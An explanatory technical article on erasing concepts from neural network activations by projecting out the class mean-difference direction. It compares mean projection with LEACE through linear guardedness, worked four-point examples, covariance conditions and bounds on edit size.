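# When removing the mean-difference direction is enough to erase a concept from a model

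## Concepts as directions in a model's activations

Concept erasure means editing the numbers inside a trained neural network so that a classifier can no longer read some property of the input from them, such as the gender of the person in a biography or whether a comment is toxic. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives two reasons for doing this. One is fairness, since a screening model cannot use gender if gender is missing from everything it works with. The other is interpretability, since the change in a model's output after a concept is removed is some measure of how much the model relied on that concept. The removal method that needs the least computation takes two averages, one subtraction and one projection. How well it works depends on how the numbers are spread out.

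### Activations, labels and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called the *activation*, for every token (a word or part of a word). X stands for the activation as it varies over inputs, and x for a single activation. The list may have thousands of entries, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per entry. Inputs that the model treats alike have activations near each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If an activation reaches far along this direction, the model is representing the input at that layer as strongly involving fur.

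Most studies represent each text with a single vector, so they have to choose how to get it from the activations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a short story after the first fifty.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because some language models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has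 plenty of support, but evidence about one concept in one layer of one model does not carry over to other concepts, layers or models. Anyone can compute a difference of averages for any labelled set of points, so the existence of that vector is no evidence that the model stores the concept along it.

The *concept label* Z, here +1 or −1, marks whether an input has the concept. The choice of what Z stands for can affect how accurately a linear classifier reads the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers to read the colour of each disc from the activations of a small model that plays the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", but 99% on the same discs with "mine" and "yours". Scherbakov and colleagues meet a related problem in their collection of 1,036 concepts, where the same concept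 set against different opposites can give different directions. They therefore define each direction by a pair, such as pursuing a goal in earnest versus gaming the reward.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to guess Z from x. A linear probe computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, and guesses +1 if the result is positive, so a flat boundary separates the points it labels +1 from the rest. *Linear guardedness* means that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss (a bowl-shaped penalty for errors, such as squared error).

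### Class means, spread and a four-point example

The *mean-difference direction*, δ, is the average of the activations with Z = +1 minus the average of those with Z = −1, so it points from the centre of the second class to the centre of the first. Karlekar and colleagues list the difference in means and logistic regression (a standard linear probe) as two separate ways of getting a concept direction. δ need not point the same way as a probe's weights, and this matters a good deal for erasure.

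Belrose and colleagues devised an example, small enough to work by hand, that shows why. The activation has two entries. The first, X₁, and the label Z are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second entry is X₂ = X₁ + Z. This gives four equally likely points. The last column of the table shows where each point goes under an edit described below.

| Point (X₁, X₂) | Z | After mean projection |
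|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) |

The two points with Z = +1 average to (0, 1) and the two with Z = −1 average to (0, −1), so the mean difference is δ = (0, 2), which points straight up when plotted.

But a probe that uses only the component along δ does rather badly. That component is X₂, which takes the values 2, 0, 0 and −2, and both classes occur at 0. The probe X₂ − X₁ gives Z exactly. X₁ carries no information about Z on its own, but subtracting it cancels the part of X₂ that is unrelated to Z.

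What X₁ and X₂ have in common shows up in their *covariance*, which describes how wide a cloud of points is along each axis and whether it leans. The *total covariance* Σ is computed from all the points together, ignoring their labels. Its diagonal entries are the variances, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates rise and fall together. In the example, X₁ has variance 1, and X₂ has variance 2 because it is the sum of two independent ±1 terms. Their covariance is 1 because X₂ contains X₁, so Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]].

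The *within-class covariance* describes the spread among points that share a label. Fix Z = +1 and what is left is (1, 2) and (−1, 0), two points on a line that climbs at 45 degrees through their centre. Their covariance is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and the pair with Z = −1 has the same. The total and the within-class matrices differ only in the bottom-right entry, the one for the direction of δ. This holds in general. If a share p of the inputs has the concept, then

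Σ = (average within-class covariance) + p(1 − p) δδᵀ,

where δδᵀ is the matrix of products of δ's entries. In words, the gap between the centres stretches the overall cloud along δ and in no other direction.

*Whitening* makes a tilted, elliptical cloud of activations round. It multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the cloud has the same variance in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated. In the example, the four points start as the corners of a slanted parallelogram, and whitening moves them to the corners of a square with sides of length 2. The two points with Z = +1 are the ends of one side, and the two with Z = −1 are the ends of the opposite side. Whitening also changes the angle between these sides and the arrow joining the class centres from 45 degrees to 90 degrees.

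With that in place the edit itself is short. *Mean projection* subtracts from each activation its component along δ:

x ↦ x − ((x·δ) / (δ·δ)) δ.

The name comes from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). The projection moves each data point parallel to δ until it reaches the hyperplane through the origin at right angles to δ. If the data are not centred, this also shifts all the points by a constant. A freshly trained probe can compensate for that shift with its constant term, but the model's later layers may not.

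In the example, mean projection sets X₂ to zero. This moves both class centres to the origin, and equal centres are exactly what linear guardedness requires. The upper pair of points is a copy of the lower pair, moved up by 2, so after the edit each of the two remaining positions holds one point with Z = +1 and one with Z = −1. No predictor, linear or nonlinear, can then recover the label. Real activations are not guaranteed to have this structure, so a nonlinear predictor might still recover the label from them.

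### Erasing and steering

The vector δ can be used for erasing or steering. *Erasing* makes the two classes indistinguishable, while *steering* moves activations towards one of them so that the model behaves as though the concept were present or absent. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes three operations on an activation: adding a multiple of δ, subtracting the component along δ, and subtracting twice that component, which reflects the activation across the hyperplane perpendicular to δ.

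These operations have different effects on the four points. Adding δ to every point moves them all up by 2 and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged, so a probe with a new constant predicts Z as well as before. Subtracting the component along δ closes the gap. Reflecting swaps the two class centres, so the concept stays perfectly readable with its sign reversed. Reflection also puts two points at (1, −2) and (−1, 2), where there were no activations originally.

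Toxicity is the standard example of why erasure and steering should be treated as separate goals. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model without the concept of toxicity may lose the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, and could then produce more toxic text. Getting polite output therefore calls for steering. The paper also shows that the two goals share some mathematics. Among affine edits (a linear map plus a shift) that change only the unwanted class's activations and make the class means equal, the one with the least squared movement adds the difference between the means to those activations. In the example, this moves the two points with Z = −1 exactly onto the two with Z = +1. Unlike mean projection, this edit requires knowing each input's class.

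*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) treats erasure and steering as separate tasks with separate tests. The erasure test trains a new classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from the edited vectors. The steering test checks whether a vector has moved towards the target concept and kept its other content.

There is some disagreement about which concepts can sensibly be erased. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent. It calls erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender or occupation, which have alternative values but no "absent" value. The theory of linear guardedness does not need an "absent" class, since it treats the two labels alike. The objection is stronger as a point about interpretation, because it is hard to say what a model should do with an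 input from which gender has been removed.

To stop linear probes from detecting a concept, a linear edit has to reduce at least one direction to zero. Shrinking a direction isn't enough. If the edit multiplies the component along δ by 0.1, a new probe can multiply its weight there by 10 and make the same predictions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports a test of a filter of this kind, which scales some coordinates down without deleting any. Across three models and seven target concepts, new probes had an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.893 on both the raw and the filtered activations.

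### From word vectors to a closed form

The methods grew out of work on word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", used principal component analysis to find the main direction of those differences, and projected it out of words that should be neutral. Later critics found that much gender information remained. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked pairs with directions learned by a series of classifiers, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Three more methods followed in 2022. R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other. The spectral method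 of Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, removes the directions that covary most with the label. Mean projection was the simplest of the three, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that it needed one projection to guard gender in word vectors, while INLP needed 10 to 15. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proved that mean projection gives linear guardedness, showed that it is equivalent to spectral removal for a two-valued concept, and derived LEACE, the affine edit that achieves the same guarantee with the smallest mean squared change. Newer work often builds on these results. For example, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes the linear information with a version of LEACE and then tries to remove the nonlinear information that remains.

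### What a user has to decide

Before projecting out δ, one has to decide which predictors must be unable to recover the concept. An auditor who will only fit linear probes needs a much weaker guarantee than someone concerned about what the model's nonlinear later layers could do with the edited activations.

Erasing a concept can also damage other information in the activations. A common measure of this damage is the *edit size*, the mean squared distance between activations before and after the edit. In the four-point example, mean projection moves two points by a distance of 2 and leaves the other two in place, so the edit size is 2. This equals the whole variance of X₂, but only half of that variance came from Z. The other half came from X₁ and was unrelated to the concept. Whether a smaller edit could have preserved that half depends on the covariance.

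A concept can remain in a model's vectors after a linear classifier can no longer detect it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on word vectors from which a linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a neural network with a single hidden layer still reached 85%.

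## Deciding which predictors must fail

Whether a concept counts as erased depends on the predictor, as with INLP's word vectors, and on how one scores that predictor. The scoring gets less attention but can matter just as much.

### The definition of linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues start with a definition that leaves open both the family of predictors and the set of losses. The family must include the constant predictors, which ignore the activation and always give the same output. The lowest average loss that a constant predictor can reach is the *trivially attainable loss*. For two equally common classes and cross-entropy (the loss that logistic regression minimises), it is log 2, about 0.693, reached by predicting 50% every time. The activations *guard* the label if, for every loss in the set, no predictor in the family gets below the trivially attainable loss.

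Linear guardedness covers all linear predictors, w·x + b, and all nonnegative losses that are convex in the predictor's output. Convexity means the loss at the average of two outputs is never more than the average of the two losses. Squared error, cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. Counting mistakes isn't a convex loss, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* allows every possible predictor, which is much stricter because the edited activations must then be statistically independent of the concept.

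Earlier papers counted mistakes. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues treated above-chance accuracy as the sign that a concept was still there. Haghighatkhah and colleagues required that no linear classifier significantly outperform one that always predicts the larger class. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) switched to losses in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They measured how much the activations let a given family of predictors lower its cross-entropy, and counted the concept as guarded if the reduction was below some small ε. Linear guardedness requires a reduction of zero under every convex loss.

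### Equal means are enough

*LEACE* shows that activations linearly guard a two-valued concept if and only if the two class means are equal (δ = 0).

Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the class means. Take any linear predictor s(x) = w·x + b and any convex loss ℓ(s, z), where z is the true label. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied within one class, this gives

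E[ℓ(s(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ ℓ(E[s(X) | Z = z], z) = ℓ(w·μ_z + b, z).

The last step holds because s is linear, so the mean score of a class equals the score of its mean activation. A linear predictor therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if every activation equalled its class mean.

Suppose that both class means equal μ. Then s has the same average output, w·μ + b, on both classes, and the constant predictor with this output has an average loss no greater than that of s. No constant predictor gets below the trivially attainable loss, so s doesn't either.

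### Unequal means always leak

For the converse it is enough to find one convex loss that a linear predictor can improve whenever the means differ. Cross-entropy will do. Let y be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of inputs that have it. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))), and the gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights is E[(q(X) − y)X]. The best constant predictor has w = 0 and q = p. Putting that in and splitting the average by class gives

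p(p − 1)μ₊ + (1 − p)p μ₋ = −p(1 − p)δ.

If the constant predictor is optimal, this gradient must be zero. Both classes occur, so p(1 − p) is positive and the mean difference δ must be zero. If δ is not zero, a small step of the weights along δ lowers the loss, and logistic regression started from the constant predictor would first move in that direction. Belrose and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the class means must be equal if the constant predictor is optimal.

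Together, the two halves make cross-entropy a test for all other convex losses. If logistic regression with unlimited data cannot beat the constant guess, the class means are equal, so no linear predictor can beat it under any convex loss.

A support vector machine can miss a leak that logistic regression would detect, so it is not a substitute. Suppose 10% of inputs have the concept, all at x = 1, and the other 90% are split evenly between 0 and 1. The means are 1 and 0.5, so x still carries information about the concept. But even at x = 1, inputs without the concept outnumber those with it by 45 to 10, so the support vector machine minimizes its hinge loss by answering −1 (concept absent) everywhere. Logistic regression would raise its predicted probability of the concept at x = 1 from the base rate of 10% to about 18%.

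### Checking an edit without training a probe

With labels of +1 and −1, the covariance between the activation and the label is 2p(1 − p)δ, so it is zero exactly when the class means are equal. Equal means are also equivalent to *statistical parity* of linear scores, which means that every linear score has the same average in both classes. Equal means imply parity by linearity, and parity implies equal means because each coordinate of the activation is itself a linear score.

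The covariance form gives a quick test for any affine edit r(x) = Px + b. The constant b has no effect on covariance, and the matrix comes out in front:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

An affine edit therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if its matrix P sends this cross-covariance to zero. For a two-valued concept, this condition is Pδ = 0. Mean projection has P = I − δδᵀ/(δ·δ), so Pδ = δ − δ = 0.

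Mean projection therefore achieves linear guardedness for any distribution with finite means. The classes need not be normally distributed, equally spread or equally common. However, the proof uses the true mean difference δ, and an estimate from a sample will differ somewhat from it.

Normality matters when nonlinear predictors must fail too. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) wanted a projection after which no function could predict a person's demographic group. Such a projection may not exist, so they required only that linear functions of the projected data be uncorrelated with the group, and showed that this is equivalent to equal group means. If each group is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, equal means make the groups' distributions identical, so no function can predict the group.

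Many matrices P satisfy Pδ = 0, including the zero matrix, which would destroy everything else in the activations. LEACE therefore also minimises the size of the edit.

### Concepts with more than two values

With k classes, the activations linearly guard the label if all k class means are equal, so an affine edit has to remove every difference between class means. These differences span at most k − 1 directions, because the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class size, add up to zero. If all the class means lie on one line, a single projection is enough.

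Belrose and colleagues erased the distinctions among 18 part-of-speech tags ("noun", "verb" and so on) from the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions. For three classes of words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues likewise used two vectors, neutral minus feminine and neutral minus masculine.

Doing these projections one after another can leave the class means unequal. For example, if three classes have means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), subtracting the first mean from each of the others gives the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) moves the means to (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting out (1, 1) next moves the third mean to (−0.5, 0.5), so it still differs from the other two. Recomputing the second difference after the first projection avoids this, as does removing the whole span of the differences at once.

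The same approach extends to several concepts. In Kleindessner and colleagues' version, erasing both gender (two values) and age group (five values) requires removing at most 1 + 4 = 5 directions. That makes the means equal across genders and across age groups, but not across combinations of the two. Treating the ten combinations as one concept could require removing nine directions.

### Predictors just outside the linear family

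Combinations matter because a predictor may have information besides the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays. The concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube, and the permitted task was diagnosing a collapsed lung. In the data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

The overall covariance between activation and tube is the sum of two parts. The first is the average covariance among images with the same diagnosis. The second is proportional to the gap between the two diagnoses' mean activations multiplied by the gap between their tube rates. Erasure makes the sum zero. If the edited activations still separate the diagnoses linearly, the second part is not zero, so the first must cancel it. Some linear information about the tube therefore remains among patients with the same diagnosis.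 This argument requires only that mean activations be equal with and without a tube, so it applies to mean projection as well as to LEACE, the method that He and colleagues tested.

The measured effect was modest for linear predictors. With LEACE fitted on the same activations under attack, a logistic regression also given the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnostic group and 0.530 in the other. (AUROC is the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance.) A variant of LEACE that removes the mean difference within each diagnosis lowered these to 0.502 and 0.483, but loses the guarantee for the whole population.

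Stacking two linear classifiers also produces a predictor outside the linear family. For example, suppose the activations form four equal clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and the label alternates between adjacent quadrants. Both class means are at the origin, so the activations linearly guard the label. But a four-way classifier can identify the quadrant by picking the highest of four linear scores, which is a nonlinear step, and a second linear classifier can then predict the label from that output.

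Ravfogel and colleagues devised this construction in their work on log-linear guardedness and tested it on BERT's representations of short biographies. They first removed gender with R-LACE, until linear classifiers predicted it with at most 2% above the majority-class accuracy. Classifiers with four to eight outputs, trained so that their choice of output would reveal gender, then recovered it perfectly. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked far less. Still, a many-way classifier's answers may reveal the concept even when its inputs are guarded activations.

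### A threshold that still works

A single linear predictor can still separate the classes well when their means are equal, even though the activations are then called "guarded." Suppose one coordinate of the edited activations is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1 in class A, and always 1 in class B. Both means are 1. A predictor that guesses B whenever the value is above 0.5 is right for all of B and 90% of A, so its accuracy is 95% if the classes are equally common. The AUROC is 0.9, since a random member of B ranks above a random member of A whenever the A value is 0.

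This is consistent with the theorem, although it looks like a counterexample. The rule predicts B when the linear score x − 0.5 is positive. A point's *margin* is its score if it belongs to B and minus its score if it belongs to A, so a negative margin means the point is misclassified.

| Point | Share of data | Margin | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.25 |
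| A at 0 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.25 |
| A at 10 | 5% | −9.5 | 9.500 | 110.25 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.925 | 5.75 |
| Best constant guess | | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |

When the classes are balanced and have equal means, every linear score has an average margin of zero. Mistakes can then be rare only if they are large enough to cancel the correct answers. Under a convex loss, these large mistakes add at least as much loss as the small successes remove, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally, whatever its size.

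Shrinking the score never brings its cross-entropy below that of the constant guess. With 0.01 × (x − 0.5), the accuracy is still 95% and the cross-entropy is about 0.00006 higher than the constant guess's. Under the hinge loss, the score x − 0.5 only ties with the best constant guess, despite its 95% accuracy, because both have an average loss of exactly 1.

The example can be changed to bring the threshold's accuracy as close to 100% as we like. If the outliers of class A are at 1,000 and have probability 0.001, the means are still equal, but the threshold is right 99.95% of the time. It can't reach 100% while the means are equal, because a boundary that separated the classes perfectly would have their means on opposite sides.

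Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that for any positive error rate, however small, there are data on which some threshold achieves it while the predictor that minimises the convex loss is wrong almost every time. In their construction, most points lie close to zero on the correct side and a few lie far away on the wrong side. If 5% of the points are at distance 1 on the wrong side, the class means coincide when the other 95% are at a distance of about 0.053. If those 95% are any closer to zero, the fitted slope reverses and the classifier gets them all wrong.

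The gap between loss and accuracy also explains an apparent disagreement about mean projection. Belrose and colleagues prove that it always achieves linear guardedness. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its points and make the projection perform poorly. Both are right by their own definitions, because the first group measures loss and the second counts misclassifications. To address misclassifications, Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer a projection based on a multidimensional median, which has a worst-case guarantee but takes a lot of computation.

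In fairness applications, the distinction affects who is selected. Both classes in the worked example have an average score of 1, which *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) calls weak demographic parity. Strong demographic parity requires the whole distribution of scores to match. If a score above 0.5 earns an interview, all of B and 10% of A are invited. Raising the cut-off to 5 excludes everyone in B but leaves A's rate at 10%. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) makes the related point that equal acceptance rates at one threshold do not imply equal rates at another.

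A bound on accuracy would limit how much yes-or-no decisions can differ between the groups, but equal group means don't provide a useful one. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, with balanced classes, if no linear classifier beats chance accuracy by ε or more, then the acceptance and rejection rates of any linear yes-or-no classifier differ between the groups by at most 4ε in total. In the worked example, the best threshold beats chance by 0.45, and the two rates differ by 0.9 each, for a total of 1.8, which equals the limit.

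### Which score to report

Which metric to report depends on the claim. To support the claim that activations linearly guard a concept, one should report the held-out cross-entropy of a logistic regression next to that of the constant guess. But most people who erase a concept are worried about decisions or guesses, so their main metric should be held-out balanced accuracy, along with AUROC if someone could use the scores to rank people or texts.

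The data used to fit the eraser are useless for this purpose. The class means are equal on those data by construction, so a logistic regression fitted to optimality returns a constant and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues got that value in every run on photographs of faces, which covered 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On new faces, the average AUROC of linear probes was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

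Reporting accuracy is not enough if the probe was trained by minimising a convex loss. In the worked example, logistic regression returns a constant even with unlimited fresh data, so it misses a threshold that classifies 95% of examples correctly. Finding the most accurate linear boundary is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues note, so no practical test can rule such a boundary out. A quick partial check is to leave the most extreme activations out of the probe's training set, then score the probe on all the held-out data. Without the outliers at 10, class A is at 0 and class B is at 1, and logistic regression finds the threshold.

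## Checking the covariance: when mean projection equals closed-form erasure

Mean projection is one of many edits that make the class means equal. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, and it uses their covariance to do so. Sometimes the covariance makes no difference and the two edits are identical. In other cases, mean projection moves the activations many times more than necessary.

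### LEACE in three steps

LEACE subtracts the overall mean μ and whitens the result with W = Σ^(−1/2). In the whitened coordinates, it uses an orthogonal projection to remove every direction that covaries with the label. It then multiplies by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening and adds μ back.

For a two-valued concept, the only direction that covaries with the label is the mean difference δ. LEACE whitens the data, which turns δ into Wδ, and then removes the component along Wδ. LEACE is therefore mean projection in whitened coordinates.

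In the four-point example, W = (1/√5) × [[3, −1], [−1, 2]]. The table shows how each point changes through the three steps, with the two middle columns multiplied by √5 so that their entries are whole numbers.

| Point | Z | Whitened (× √5) | Projected (× √5) | Unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
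| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection sends both points in the upper pair to (1, 0), moving one by 2 and leaving the other in place. LEACE sends both to their midpoint, (1, 1), moving each by 1.

Multiplying the three steps together gives a single matrix. The orthogonal projection onto Wδ is Wδδᵀ W / (δᵀWWδ). Unwhitening cancels the W on its left, and the two Ws on its right combine into Σ⁻¹. The results for the two edits are:

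- LEACE: P = I − δδᵀΣ⁻¹ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)
- Mean projection: P = I − δδᵀ / (δᵀδ)

If the data has no variance in some directions, Σ has no inverse, so LEACE uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ only on the directions with variance. The formula still works because a gap between the class means creates variance along δ.

### Why no affine edit is smaller

Belrose and colleagues give two proofs that LEACE is optimal. The binary case has a short one.

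An affine edit that keeps the overall mean in place subtracts A(x − μ) from each activation, where A = I − P. Linear guardedness requires Pδ = 0, which is the same as Aδ = δ. If a is the i-th row of A, then a·δ must equal δᵢ, the i-th entry of δ. The edit size is the sum over rows of aᵀΣa, the variance of the amount that the edit subtracts from each coordinate. Since no row affects another, we can minimise them one at a time. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

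(a·δ)² = ((Σ^(1/2)a) · (Σ^(−1/2)δ))² ≤ (aᵀΣa)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

So the variance in row i is at least δᵢ² / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and it reaches this minimum only when a is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. Stacking the best rows gives A = δδᵀΣ⁻¹ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which is LEACE. Its edit size is (δ·δ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Because the rows are independent, LEACE is still the best choice when errors in some coordinates matter ten times as much as errors in others. Weighting the rows accordingly changes the total error but not the best choice for any row. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, including distances that weight combinations of coordinates, so we don't have to decide in advance which directions matter most to the model.

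### Deleting one direction and measuring along another

Both edits have the form

x ↦ x − (w·(x − μ)) δ, with w·δ = 1,

apart from the constant in mean projection, which comes up below. They move activations only along δ, and the vector w sets how far each one moves. Call w·(x − μ) the *readout*. Mean projection uses w = δ / (δᵀδ), so its readout is the component along δ itself. LEACE uses w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). In the example, mean projection reads X₂/2, which mixes the label with X₁. LEACE reads (X₂ − X₁)/2, which is exactly Z/2.

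The direction Σ⁻¹δ is the *discriminant direction*, which linear discriminant analysis uses to separate two classes. Among all weighted sums of the coordinates, it gives the largest squared gap between the class means relative to the variance. Least-squares regression of the label on the activation gives weights in the same direction.

LEACE can also be understood as regression. Each activation has a component along δ and a part perpendicular to δ. Both edits leave the perpendicular part unchanged. Mean projection replaces the component along δ with a constant, while LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the perpendicular part. This prediction doesn't bring back the difference in class means, because the perpendicular part has the same average in both classes, and so does any linear function of it. In the example, the best prediction of X₂ from X₁ is X₁, so the edited points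 lie on the line X₂ = X₁.

A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, proves a result that helps explain why we measure along the best direction for reading the concept but delete a different one. Under any convex loss that never decreases when a score moves away from the correct class, such as cross-entropy, every linear predictor that beats the constant guess must have weights with a positive inner product with δ, though these predictors may point in very different directions. Deleting the discriminant direction by orthogonal projection would leave some of them working. In the four-point example, that direction is (−1, 1), and projecting it out leaves the class means separated by (1, 1).

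### The eigenvector condition

The two edits are the same exactly when their readouts agree, which requires Σ⁻¹δ to be a multiple of δ. Multiplying by Σ turns this into

Σδ = λδ for some number λ,

so δ must be an eigenvector of the total covariance, or in other words lie along one of the principal axes of the cloud of activations. An equivalent statement is easier to interpret: the component along δ must be uncorrelated with every component perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part then has nothing to contribute to the prediction, and LEACE also sets the component along δ to a constant. The four points fail the test because Σδ = (2, 4), which isn't a multiple of δ = (0, 2).

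We can run the same test on the average within-class covariance, S. Since Σ = S + p(1 − p)δδᵀ,

Σδ = Sδ + p(1 − p)(δ·δ)δ.

The last term is already a multiple of δ, so δ is an eigenvector of Σ if and only if it is an eigenvector of S. If S is invertible, the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after adding a term like δδᵀ, goes further:

Σ⁻¹δ = S⁻¹δ / (1 + p(1 − p)δᵀS⁻¹δ).

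So Σ⁻¹δ and S⁻¹δ point the same way. Textbooks usually define linear discriminant analysis with S, and LEACE could use S too, since the denominator cancels from its formula. But this requires S to be invertible. For the four points, S is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has no inverse because X₂ − X₁ does not vary within a class. Their total covariance does have an inverse, so LEACE still works when computed with Σ.

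The simplest case in which the edits coincide is Σ = I, where every direction is an eigenvector. The usual way to suppress a concept by steering takes a vector s, normally the mean difference, and replaces an activation h with h − (h·s)s. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is LEACE when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The result also requires s to have length 1, though the paper describes this rescaling as optional. After whitening, the mean difference of the four points has length 2. Without rescaling, the edit would multiply the component along s by 1 − 4 = −3, which would reverse the concept's sign but leave it fully readable.

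Identity covariance is a much stronger requirement than the eigenvector condition. The data could be a thousand times wider in one direction than in another, and the two edits would still agree if δ lay along a principal axis. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as many data pipelines do, does not guarantee that they agree, because it makes the variances equal but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the example, the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.71 before and after rescaling.

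### How much larger the edit becomes

Let u be δ scaled to length 1. For centred activations, mean projection removes all the variance along u, so its edit size is uᵀΣu. The edit size of LEACE is 1 / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u). Dividing one by the other gives

ratio = (uᵀΣu)(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The ratio is at least 1 by Cauchy–Schwarz, and it equals 1 exactly when u is an eigenvector of Σ. For the four points, uᵀΣu = 2 and uᵀΣ⁻¹u = 1. The edit sizes are 2 and 1, as Belrose and colleagues report for this example.

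LEACE removes only the part of the component along δ that a linear regression on the perpendicular part can't predict. If that regression explains a share R² of that component's variance, the ratio is 1 / (1 − R²). In the example, X₁ explains half the variance of X₂, so the ratio is 2. If the perpendicular part explained 90%, the ratio would be 10.

How bad can it get? Kantorovich's inequality gives a limit in terms of the *condition number* κ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest:

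ratio ≤ (κ + 1)² / (4κ).

To prove the bound above, let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ. Every eigenvalue λ satisfies (λ − m)(M − λ) ≥ 0, which rearranges to 1/λ ≤ (m + M − λ)/(mM). Averaging this inequality over the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of u along the eigenvectors, gives uᵀΣ⁻¹u ≤ (m + M − v)/(mM), where v = uᵀΣu. The ratio is v times uᵀΣ⁻¹u, so it is at most v(m + M − v)/(mM). This is largest when v is halfway between m and M, where it equals (m + M)²/(4mM).

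With κ = 100 the bound is 25.5, and a network can easily have a larger condition number. In an experiment with digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports covariance eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6, which makes κ about 2,440 and the bound about 610.

The ratio can be far below the bound, which it reaches only when δ is an equal mixture of the widest and narrowest axes. For example, if δ has equal components along 100 axes, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1, then κ is still 100 but the ratio is only 1.97. If half the axes had variance 100 and half had variance 1, the ratio would reach the bound of 25.5.

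A large condition number can even be a sign that mean projection will do well. Change the second coordinate of the example to X₂ = X₁ + aZ, so that a sets the strength of the concept:

| Strength a | κ | Kantorovich bound | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 402 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 3.36 | 1.11 |

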